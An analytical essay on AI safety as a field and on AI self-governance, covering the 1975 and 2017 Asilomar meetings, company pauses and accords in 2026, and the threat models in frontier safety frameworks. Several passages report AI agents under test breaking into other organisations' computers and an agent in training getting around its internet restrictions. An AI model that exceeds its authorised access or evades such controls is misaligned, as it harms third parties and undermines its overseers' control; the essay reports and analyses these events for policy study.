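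The comparison with AIDS activists is weakest on the question of who was in danger. Many of the activists had the disease or were losing friends to it, and they knew things about being a patient that researchers did not. People in AI safety believe that they are in danger too, but they believe the same of everyone else, so this gives them no special knowledge or right to speak. The activists also had a kind of leverage that early AI safety researchers lacked, because clinical trials needed volunteers who would follow the rules, while AI developers did not need LessWrong's permission.

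AIDS activists and AI safety researchers differ in money and connections, but less simply than one might expect. Epstein stresses that the leading AIDS activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, from communities with unusual political influence and fund-raising ability for an oppressed group. But they did not have billionaires funding a new research field, or friends running the drug companies.

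Both groups also changed as they succeeded. Some activists who had attacked fastidious trials came to want them, because the benefits of the available drugs were disputed and they needed solid evidence. Others accused them of losing touch, and a division opened between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. One former activist told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." AI safety researchers who claim to speak for humanity, or for people not yet born, face a harder version of this problem, since people with AIDS could at least attend a meeting and disagree.

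### Money, careers and culture

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies the field as an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. It dates the community to the early 2000s and identifies four activities that hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

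These activities reinforce one another. Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, and chooses a career to reduce the risks from AI. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in the evenings reads safety research posted on the same forums. Students of medicine and economics also learn their profession's values along with its methods, but it is more unusual for one small network to supply a person's friends, career advice, research funding and moral purpose.

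The funding grew quickly. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruist causes through the FTX Future Fund, which paid for organisations, research and media projects. His exchange went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the community was still thriving.

Prizes show how hard it is to judge whether such a community is open to criticism. In September 2022 the same fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its probability estimates about AI. The size of the prize suggests openness, but entrants had to persuade people who already thought in terms of such probabilities, which put anyone who thought the whole method misguided at a disadvantage.

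Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths. A forum post can appear the day its author finishes it, while a journal article may take a year. But a journal editor can send the article to an economist who has no personal ties to the author.

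More recent evidence suggests that some of the field's narrowness came from ordinary computer science. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Technical researchers collaborated with other disciplines least often, and they valued studies of people less than researchers who study AI in its social setting did. But researchers of every kind said they would value doing more of these studies than they did.

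Cost was one reason researchers favored computational work over studies with human participants. One interviewee put the price of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had needed about $300,000 for a human study and lost the grant. Prestige was another reason. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. These reasons have little to do with longtermism or the singularity. AI safety researchers may have picked up machine learning's preference for what they could measure cheaply on a computer, much as the AIDS activists picked up the habits of orthodox medicine when they entered it.

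Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, which was meant to bring the fields together, and their interviewees were probably more interested in human research than their peers were. One interviewee said that even there, "the safety groups have money and presence".

### Dissenters or a new technocracy?

In 1976 the sociologist David Bloor argued that scholars should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. Until then, historians had often explained accepted science by the evidence and rejected science by prejudice, religion or money. This principle of symmetry became one of the foundations of STS. It implies that scholars who look for social causes of the AI safety movement's beliefs should also look for social causes of its opponents' beliefs, rather than assume that the opponents simply looked at the facts.

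O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence spread because a rich movement gave it money and access to power, and that it serves AI companies by presenting them as humanity's indispensable guardians. He also argues that it distracts governments from people such as the warehouse worker whose every movement is directed by an algorithm. He acknowledges that early theorists clarified some questions about control, but he never asks what interests their opponents had. In the 2010s, machine learning researchers were trying to win respect and money for a discipline that had disappointed its funders more than once, and talk of killer robots would not have helped. LeCun doubted the danger while working for Meta, which wanted to sell AI products.

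Field's explanation is one-sided in the opposite direction, because he asks whether sceptics have read enough but not whether believers have spent too long reading each other's work.

A symmetrical analysis does not show that the dissenters are right. AIDS research had another kind of dissenter, the Berkeley molecular biologist Peter Duesberg, who denied that HIV causes AIDS. According to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, Epstein's later book covers both the dispute over the cause of AIDS and the activists' campaign over treatment. Duesberg had far better credentials than Harrington and was disastrously wrong. A sociologist can use the same ideas about credibility to explain how each man won a hearing, but needs virology to judge which of them deserved it.

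O'Sullivan's account of power fits some of the facts. AI executives warn of catastrophe while raising billions to build the technology, and a company that claims to be the responsible one has an excuse to hurry. But he says the guardian's role requires minimal regulation, and many people in AI safety have campaigned for more regulation. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety backed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. His theory also does not easily explain why the same people gave the same warnings before 2010, when there was hardly anything to sell.

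Both readings are partly right, but about different periods. In 2005, critics of expert rule had good reason to defend Yudkowsky's right to be heard. An official who now decides which dangers a state institute tests for has to justify her choices like any other expert, even if people treated her teachers badly.

### Do the arguments rest on undefended assumptions?

The funding behind warnings about AI cannot settle whether AI is dangerous, since wealthy people sometimes fund ideas that are true. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the assumptions behind arguments about existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of peer-reviewed research for papers on the subject and narrowed 233 results to 81.

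Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable proportion of papers linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or some other mental state. One paper predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Authors often assumed that such states would emerge as performance improved, which many philosophers and neuroscientists dispute. Other papers gave figures for things that cannot be calculated. One proposed 5% as an acceptable level of AI risk, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. They object that such figures seem precise and make authors look like experts on the future.

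Their most important finding is that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, electricity, money and politics that AI depends on. One exception was by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that a machine trying to improve itself would run into limited resources and increasingly difficult research. Papers that predict an intelligence explosion ought to explain how the machine would get past these limits, but most did not.

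AI safety researchers have a good answer to the complaint about consciousness. Eden wrote ten years earlier that the danger came from indifference, and that researchers in the field repeatedly warned against imagining machines as people. Instrumental convergence does not require feelings. A chess program protects its queen because losing it makes winning less likely, and a more general system might protect its power supply for the same reason. The papers about machine sentience rely on a much weaker argument than the one most AI safety researchers make.

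They can also object to the sample. Bareis and colleagues chose the two databases because they expected the journals in them to check arguments rigorously, and then found a great many bad arguments there. They acknowledge that critics of the existential risk literature seem to publish elsewhere, but so do many of its proponents. *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in 2024, devotes a chapter to the chips, power stations and investment that superhuman AI would need. It would not have appeared in either database. (Aschenbrenner has since started an investment fund, which is the sort of interest that Bareis and colleagues want readers to check.)

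Bareis and colleagues are less careful about politics than about the papers. They say ties between Vice President J. D. Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen has ridiculed the idea of existential risk from AI, and Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

They conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policy makers must treat as a priority. That does not follow from their evidence, because a danger can be real even if 81 papers argue for it badly. Their search also predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers. The agents did not need to be conscious to do this, although running them took a great many chips.

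## Can AI developers govern themselves?

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar, where biologists had drawn up rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. The institute hoped that AI researchers could agree on principles for their own field. The attendees included both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent about fifteen years warning about superhuman AI, and Andrew Ng, who had compared such warnings to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk also came. By 2026 they headed Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so whether AI developers can govern themselves had become largely a question about their companies.

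### How 157 people agreed on 23 principles

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critique of the conference, puts attendance at over 1,000. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the institute's own account, lists 157 people, one of them only as a question mark. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director took part, gives 150. Blue and Hogan may have been thinking of the people who signed the principles afterwards, of whom IIIM counted more than 2,000. The mistake weakens their case, since a hand-picked group of 157 is much more exclusive than a group of over 1,000.

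The guests included economists, lawyers, philosophers and a film actor, but most speakers were AI researchers or technology executives. The conference lasted two and a half days, with half a day each for opening talks, economics, human-level AI, superintelligence, and law and ethics. Participants accepted an informal confidentiality rule, the "FrieNDA", so the institute published talks only with the speaker's approval.

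The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how conference participants agreed on a set of AI principles. Before the conference, the organisers read reports on the promise and dangers of AI, condensed the recommendations into a list, and asked the guests to suggest changes. At Asilomar, small groups argued over the wording and sometimes produced several versions of one principle. The organisers then surveyed the participants on each version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

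The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains 23 principles, of which five concern research, thirteen ethics and values, and five "longer-term issues". Under principle 5, for example, teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Under principle 15, the wealth that AI creates should benefit all of humanity. Under principle 22, systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". The document has received 5,720 signatures.

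A 90% agreement rule favours principles that hardly anyone could object to. Nobody at Asilomar had to say which measures would be strict enough for principle 22, who would check them, or what would happen to a company that ignored them. The biologists of 1975 were much more specific, matching types of experiment to types of laboratory. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* makes this comparison and concludes that AI still needs an industry-wide agreement on which research is hazardous and how to limit it.

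Vague principles also leave the public dependent on the people who interpret them. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, a response to the conference, points out that without more openness people would have to trust "technology elites" to resolve the ambiguities reasonably. Blue and Hogan give the example of principle 12, which gives people rights over "the data they generate". A tenant might generate her own search history, but the principle does not obviously cover a file that a landlord's software has compiled about her.

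### Three charges against the organisers

Blue and Hogan accuse the institute of using the Asilomar model to promote its beliefs, keep the public out, and strengthen the industry's control over AI.

These beliefs are part of longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live in the distant future is a moral priority, which makes preventing human extinction extremely important. Blue and Hogan think the conference drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance. At least one participant, the University of Washington computer scientist Dan Weld, partly agreed. He signed the principles but worried that the one on future capabilities implied that superhuman AI was imminent. He considered that a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill people.

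The charge is still overstated. Only five of the principles are about the longer term, while others cover privacy, explanations for decisions in court, and shared prosperity. Two of the five sessions were about human-level AI or superintelligence. Blue and Hogan also misdescribe effective altruism, the movement they are criticising, as a concept of Nick Bostrom's that favours creating wealth as the best way to help the public.

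The critics have a stronger case about influence. An invited group chose the Asilomar principles, and in 2023 a member of the California Assembly introduced a resolution, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), to endorse them as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. By that August the resolution was before a judiciary committee.

The second charge, about participation, is largely right, although Blue and Hogan get a detail wrong. They name Meredith Whittaker among the leading critics who were "conspicuously absent", but Conn lists her among the people in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, whose work on AI's environmental harms they cite, spoke on the law panel, and the heads of Human Rights Watch's arms division and the American Civil Liberties Union also spoke. So the organisers invited some critics, but they chose which ones, and no speaker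 came from a trade union. The Future of Life Institute says that its conferences are "invite-only" and that meetings of experts can improve "our collective future".

Blue and Hogan write that the people and institutions behind the conference all had financial interests in AI. Three of the seven members of its scientific committee had posts at Microsoft, Google or IBM, but the other four were professors at MIT, Berkeley and Cornell. The sponsors included Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, along with a foundation and an academic research centre. Industry had far more influence than it did among the biologists in 1975, but less than Blue and Hogan claim.

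### The organisers' answer

The institute's best defence is that it has since asked governments to restrain the industry. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter cited the Asilomar principles and collected 31,810 signatures. If the laboratories would not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also wrote, as an STS scholar might, that decisions about losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

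One signatory argued in *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Americans were imposing the risk of extinction on the other 96% of humanity without their consent or oversight.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI ethics researchers replied that the letter's phrases, such as "powerful digital minds", exaggerated what the systems could do and diverted attention from the companies responsible for them. Blue and Hogan add that the letter gave society only "a chance to adapt" to AI, when society should have had a chance to shape it. This is a fair criticism of the phrase, but less fair to the letter as a whole, which also asked for new regulators.

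No leading laboratory paused in response to the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Elon Musk signed the letter, although he had registered a new AI company earlier that month. Blue and Hogan wrote the following year, with good reason, that the profit motive made the prospects of a moratorium "slim to none".

The institute later became more explicit about democracy. In 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was a scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". In February 2026 its president, Max Tegmark, said that people's safety and rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy". These demands don't excuse the guest list of 2017, but they are hard to see as a way to keep industry in control.

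### Too narrow in 1975, too broad in 2017

STS scholars usually criticise the 1975 conference for considering only dangers that biologists understood. Blue and Hogan repeat this criticism, but they also contrast the biologists' attention to laboratory safety with the AI researchers' "doomsday speculations" about dangers that nobody understands. It seems unclear what agenda would have satisfied them.

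One principle that supports both criticisms is that the people who build a technology should not decide alone which of its dangers matter. Stilgoe's *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* stresses this about the 1975 meeting, where the researchers whom the rules would govern also set the agenda. The same was largely true of the 2017 meeting. But this principle gives no reason to prioritize present harms over distant ones. A citizens' assembly that chose to spend a week on human extinction would satisfy it, while a meeting of company engineers who discussed only biased recruitment software would not.

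Blue and Hogan also seem to want known harms to come before speculative ones. That is a sensible priority for a regulator with a small budget. Applied to 1975, however, it mostly favours the biologists, whose most immediate worry was a laboratory accident, though they could still be criticised for ignoring patents. It has also become a weak objection to the 2017 agenda, because by 2026 AI systems acting outside their developers' control were a real problem for several companies.

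A third possibility is that experts choose to address the dangers that are convenient for them. Andrew Maynard, a risk researcher who attended the 2017 meeting, made a similar point that November in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017). He observed that a company that badly wants to do something tends to define risk in ways that benefit it. In 1975, defining the problem as containment allowed the experiments to resume. In 2017, a company could endorse strict controls on self-improving AI without giving anything up, because it had no such AI to control. This explanation fits both meetings, and researchers can test it by watching what developers do once the controls require them to give something up.

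### Berg's warning and three older technologies

Blue and Hogan judge the AI conference by Paul Berg's warning that it is too late for this kind of self-governance once company scientists dominate a field. Quartz applied his essay to AI, noting that most of the scientists who worked on recombinant DNA in the 1970s were at public institutions, while a few powerful companies drive generative AI. OpenAI, for instance, would not explain how it had trained GPT-4, citing competition as one reason.

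Cobb (2025) points out in *Money and murder* that companies also sent representatives to the 1975 meeting, so the contrast is not quite as clean as this suggests. But most of the biologists depended on federal grants, so the National Institutes of Health could make keeping their promises a condition of funding. No public body has that power over OpenAI or Anthropic. A company that waits seven months also risks more than a biologist did, since it could lose its customers and then its investors, rather than a publication to a rival.

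In *We've Been Here Before*, the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser compare AI with nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and forensic technologies such as the polygraph. They conclude that voluntary restraint by researchers has rarely, if ever, been enough.

Their nuclear example shows how restraint can backfire. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, to avoid helping Germany build a bomb. Some refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries. Szilard then proposed that journals record the date of each paper but delay printing it, and some journals did. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that fewer American papers on fission were appearing. He took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed his government harder to take the matter seriously.

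The polygraph fits their argument less well, since its inventor, John Larson, wanted police to use it. It instead illustrates the weakness of rules that cover only one setting. American judges began excluding polygraph evidence in the 1920s, but employers could still use the machine. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment estimated that by 1983 employers were giving over a million tests a year, and it found little evidence that the tests worked. An AI rule that applied only to products on sale would leave a similar gap, because developers also run powerful systems inside their own companies.

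Aidinoff and Kaiser do not assume that governments will do better than developers. After World War II, American officials classified whole categories of nuclear research by default and used secrecy to silence scientists who disagreed with them. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a shorter version of their argument in *Issues in Science and Technology*, calls this "a cautionary tale of bureaucratic overreach and political abuse".

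The boards that review medical research offer AI developers a better model. In 1974, after revelations that researchers had left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis, Congress required federally funded institutions to submit studies on people to a local board. At least one member had to represent "nonscientific" concerns. Researchers found the boards slow and bureaucratic, but medical research continued. The boards can refuse to approve a study, a power that no outsider had over the AI companies when they ran into trouble in 2026.

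### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for this change is that if the most careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful one may end up in front. But a company with a large lead has the least to lose by pausing, so Anthropic kept its promise only for the situation in which it would be easiest to keep.

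On 20 July OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it then imposed a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

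OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the company was halting all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for release in October, because it had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

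These decisions count against the view that AI companies will never put safety before profit. OpenAI gave up a major release during intense competition, without a court order. Blue and Hogan's "slim to none" was too pessimistic, at least about temporary and partial pauses.

OpenAI's pauses are much weaker evidence that self-governance works. The first pauses followed attacks on other people's computers, and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on itself four days before OpenAI identified the probable culprit. OpenAI decided which work to stop, for how long, and when its safeguards were good enough to restart. It restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, on 3 September, and the next incident came on 20 September.

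The companies' motives are also hard to determine. By late September, a Senate investigation of OpenAI and a Federal Trade Commission probe of several laboratories were under way. A company might pause because it is worried about its model or about what Congress might do. The biologists of 1975 also hoped to avoid legislation, and they still took real precautions. But companies that hold back because they fear regulation may stop doing so once the threat passes.

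### Evaluators, an accord and some laws

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

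Embedded evaluators could address part of Berg's worry, because their salaries need not depend on the next release. Much will depend on who appoints them, whether they can publish findings the company dislikes, and whether anyone has to act on those findings. They could check whether a model escapes its restrictions, but they could not settle whether the company should build it. Coordination between companies is harder still, because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law unless a government approves the arrangement, and one large company that declines to join can undermine it.

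On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press reported it as an accord to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Like the principles of 2017, it depends on the signatories continuing to agree with it, though outsiders can at least ask for proof that there is an auditor.

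Some rules apply whether or not the companies agree to them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers, test their models, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

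These laws depart less from self-governance than they appear to. They mostly require a developer to write its own account of the dangers and keep to it, so the company still does much of the framing. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, until December 2027 at the earliest (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). People who think the industry's attention to catastrophe crowds out concern for everyday harms can point to this timetable, though businesses' complaints about compliance costs explain the delay more simply.

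OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September. It may have concluded that voluntary promises are not enough when rivals can ignore them. A single national law could also spare it from complying with a different one in every state.

### How anyone could tell that self-governance works

A clean record would not be enough to show that AI developers can govern themselves, for the same reason that it proves little about the biologists' rules of the 1970s. It would be a better sign if a company stopped at a limit it had already published, when no outsider had noticed a problem and a competitor stood to gain. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because its own tests found the fault before the public could use the model, although the public learned about it from a newspaper.

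We would learn more from near misses than from accidents, because near misses are more common. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and investigators learn from errors that hurt nobody. AI developers could do something similar. An embedded evaluator could then compare what a company had reported with what its staff had seen.

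The new laws will also help test whether AI companies disclose incidents reliably on their own. Until now, outsiders have mostly known about the incidents that the companies or their victims chose to disclose. When developers have to report serious incidents to New York, officials can compare the number with what the same companies disclosed voluntarily in 2026. A sudden jump could mean that companies had been withholding incidents, but it could also mean that more capable models cause more of them. If the reports include old incidents that nobody had disclosed, however, it will be difficult to argue that the companies should have been left to police themselves.

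## Do AI developers' threat models leave out what matters?

The new AI laws mostly leave developers to describe the dangers of their own products, so the laws may not cover a harm that developers overlook. The most important descriptions are in the frontier safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, says such frameworks laid a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

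All three companies have detailed plans for managing the risks from weapons and from AI that speeds up AI research, but none sets a threshold for job losses, surveillance or emotional dependence on chatbots. Critics attribute this to how risk is framed by the companies, which say they deal with such harms elsewhere.

### How a developer gets from a harm to a safeguard

A developer starts a threat model by choosing a harm to consider. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe" harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One of the harms OpenAI chose was a biological attack by terrorists.

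Next, the developer describes a route to the harm. OpenAI imagines a "novice" with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon but lacks the practical skill. A good enough AI model might be able to identify the novice's mistakes, which a textbook can't do.

The developer then decides how capable a model must be to make this route significantly easier. OpenAI has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives the novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, or could complete the whole process through connected equipment without human help. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the company identifies the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm and sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities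 a model would need to cause that harm.

Testers can't let a novice build a weapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes, such as checking whether the model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. Google also sets an "alert threshold", meant to warn it before a model reaches the dangerous level. OpenAI runs cheap tests on every model and brings in human experts when it needs better evidence. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may act as if the model has. It did this with computer security in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in a coming model, Astra.

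The last step is to add safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several for biological weapons, including programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones, rewards for outsiders who find ways around these programs, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. It has promised to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal committee recommends what to do, and OpenAI's executives can accept or reject its advice.

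### Which harms have a threshold

The table shows which harms have a capability threshold that can trigger safeguards.

| Harm | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No separate one | Yes |
| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that acts against its operators | Under study | Yes | Yes |
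| Large-scale manipulation | No | No | Exploratory |
| Concentration of power | No | In part | No |
| Job losses | No | No | No |
| Surveillance | No | No | No |
| Emotional dependence | No | No | No |

Anthropic's "in part" refers to its threshold for automated research, which covers fields where rapid progress could disrupt "the global balance of power". Once AI reaches that threshold, Anthropic thinks developers should also be able to stop their own staff, including the chief executive, from misusing it. These are serious precautions against a coup or a rogue insider, but they don't apply to a company that becomes too powerful by selling a very good product.

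The companies have disagreed most visibly about manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped testing how persuasive its models were, by which time recent ones had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the clearer categories in OpenAI's new framework, while others, including former employee Steven Adler, had concerns about it. Five months after OpenAI's change, Google added a category for "harmful manipulation", as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. The two companies build similar products and read the same research, so their choices probably reflect different judgements about which harms belong in a framework.

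OpenAI is unusually open about how it chooses which capabilities to track. It tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It took some of these criteria from a framework by Meta, so the two companies may share blind spots.

The omitted harms fail these tests for different reasons. Job losses could easily be severe, because American workers earn more than $10 trillion a year, and losing 2% of that would cost them more than $200 billion. But job losses would probably happen gradually, and governments could do something about them, so they fail the last test.

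Surveillance can count as a new harm under OpenAI's criteria. Governments could already spy on people in 2021, but OpenAI also counts a harm as new if nobody could previously have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost. A government would once have needed a huge number of clerks to read every private message in a country. Surveillance fails the criteria mainly because OpenAI measures severity by deaths, injuries and financial losses, and a population that is afraid to speak freely may suffer none of these.

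The same definition excludes concentrated power until the people who hold it kill someone or severely damage the economy. This is odd, because concentrated power may be harder to remedy than the damage from a cyberattack, since people with enough power can prevent anyone from taking it away.

Emotional dependence is the least dramatic of these harms. Even if a thousand widowers each talked to a chatbot for six hours a day and stopped seeing their friends, the harm would fall far below OpenAI's threshold. The total harm could still be large if hundreds of millions of people use the product.

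AI experts do not all share the companies' priorities. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts about the risks from AI. The companies have thresholds for two of the five risks that these experts thought most likely to cause catastrophe even after precautions: dangerous capabilities and weapons. The companies have nothing comparable for environmental harm or for inequality and unemployment, and very little for concentration of power.

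### Jasanoff's questions and a biological weapon

Critics could fairly say that biological misuse is the example that most favors the developers, since nearly everyone agrees it would be terrible. That makes it a good test of whether Jasanoff's four questions add anything to a competent threat model.

To examine framing, she asks what the technology is for. OpenAI says that biological skill can unlock "discoveries and cures". Its threat model addresses how to release such a model without helping terrorists, but not whether a general-purpose chatbot needs advanced skill in virology. A developer could instead sell that skill only to laboratories whose identity it has verified. Anthropic already does something similar by letting trusted users bypass some of its filters.

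Framing also affects what a company counts as its own contribution to risk. Google measures risk against a world without generative AI, which is sensible because otherwise each new model would seem only slightly more dangerous than the last. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider whether other companies already offer models that are as capable and less well protected. If several developers reasoned this way, each could use the others' models to justify releasing its own.

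The developers assess vulnerability mostly by counting casualties. How many people die in an epidemic also depends on whether they can afford to stay home from work and whether the nearest hospital can isolate patients. A nurse in a poor district could tell developers things about these conditions that a virologist could not. Anthropic promises to advise governments on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats, and OpenAI calls for work on pandemic preparedness at its Critical threshold. Taking vulnerability seriously would mean asking which clinics this work would reach first.

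Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to explain whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks, but the benefits and risks may go to different people. The company earns the revenue and some patients may get new medicines, while people who have never used AI share the danger. The safeguards may also burden some people more than others. A researcher studying Lassa fever at a small Nigerian university may find it harder than a colleague at Harvard to prove that she deserves an exemption from the filters.

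Learning is difficult because there may never be an attack to learn from. Developers have to infer the danger from substitute tests, and Google admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Developers do revise their ideas, as Anthropic did in May 2026 when it changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the danger it had in mind. Jasanoff would also want to hear from people who might interpret the same test results differently, and Anthropic's plan for outside review of its risk reports could help if the reviewers include such people.

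Jasanoff's questions are more useful for deciding who should get the model and which defences to pay for than for testing the model. A biologist still has to find out whether it can help a novice, and the questions will not change that test or help her do it.

### The critics' case

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its first framework, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had helped run American science policy, criticised the priorities of AI safety in the journal Science. They thought a purely technical agenda was inadequate for both present and future harms, so they did not ask researchers to choose present harms over future ones. Their article is now mainly of historical interest, and its complaint about technical methods has dated somewhat because developers now plan for dishonest employees as well as faulty models. But most of the harms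 that worried AI's critics in 2023 still have no threshold in developers' frameworks.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West ask who decides how safe is safe enough. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought technical experts in a democracy should estimate a risk but leave others to decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people.

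Engineers in older industries often have to meet numerical limits on failure. A shutdown system at a chemical plant, for example, might have to work at least 99 times out of 100. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without defining it or saying how often a safeguard may fail. They also object to how developers use the term "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Aviation authorities approve a specific design of aircraft rather than vehicles in general. A general-purpose model, by contrast, has no single use and might help to write a poem or plan a military operation.

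The critics' demand for numbers is only partly convincing. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times, but nobody knows how many terrorists will try to misuse a chatbot, so an official figure could be as misleading as the old estimates for reactor accidents. Their objection about authority is more convincing, because Google itself decides whether its remaining risk is "acceptable". Anthropic largely concedes this point, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

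Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse AI developers of using competition to justify lower standards. They are writing mainly about military AI and China, but the charge fits the commercial race too. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause because its rivals might not pause, and so let those rivals help decide how much risk the public bears.

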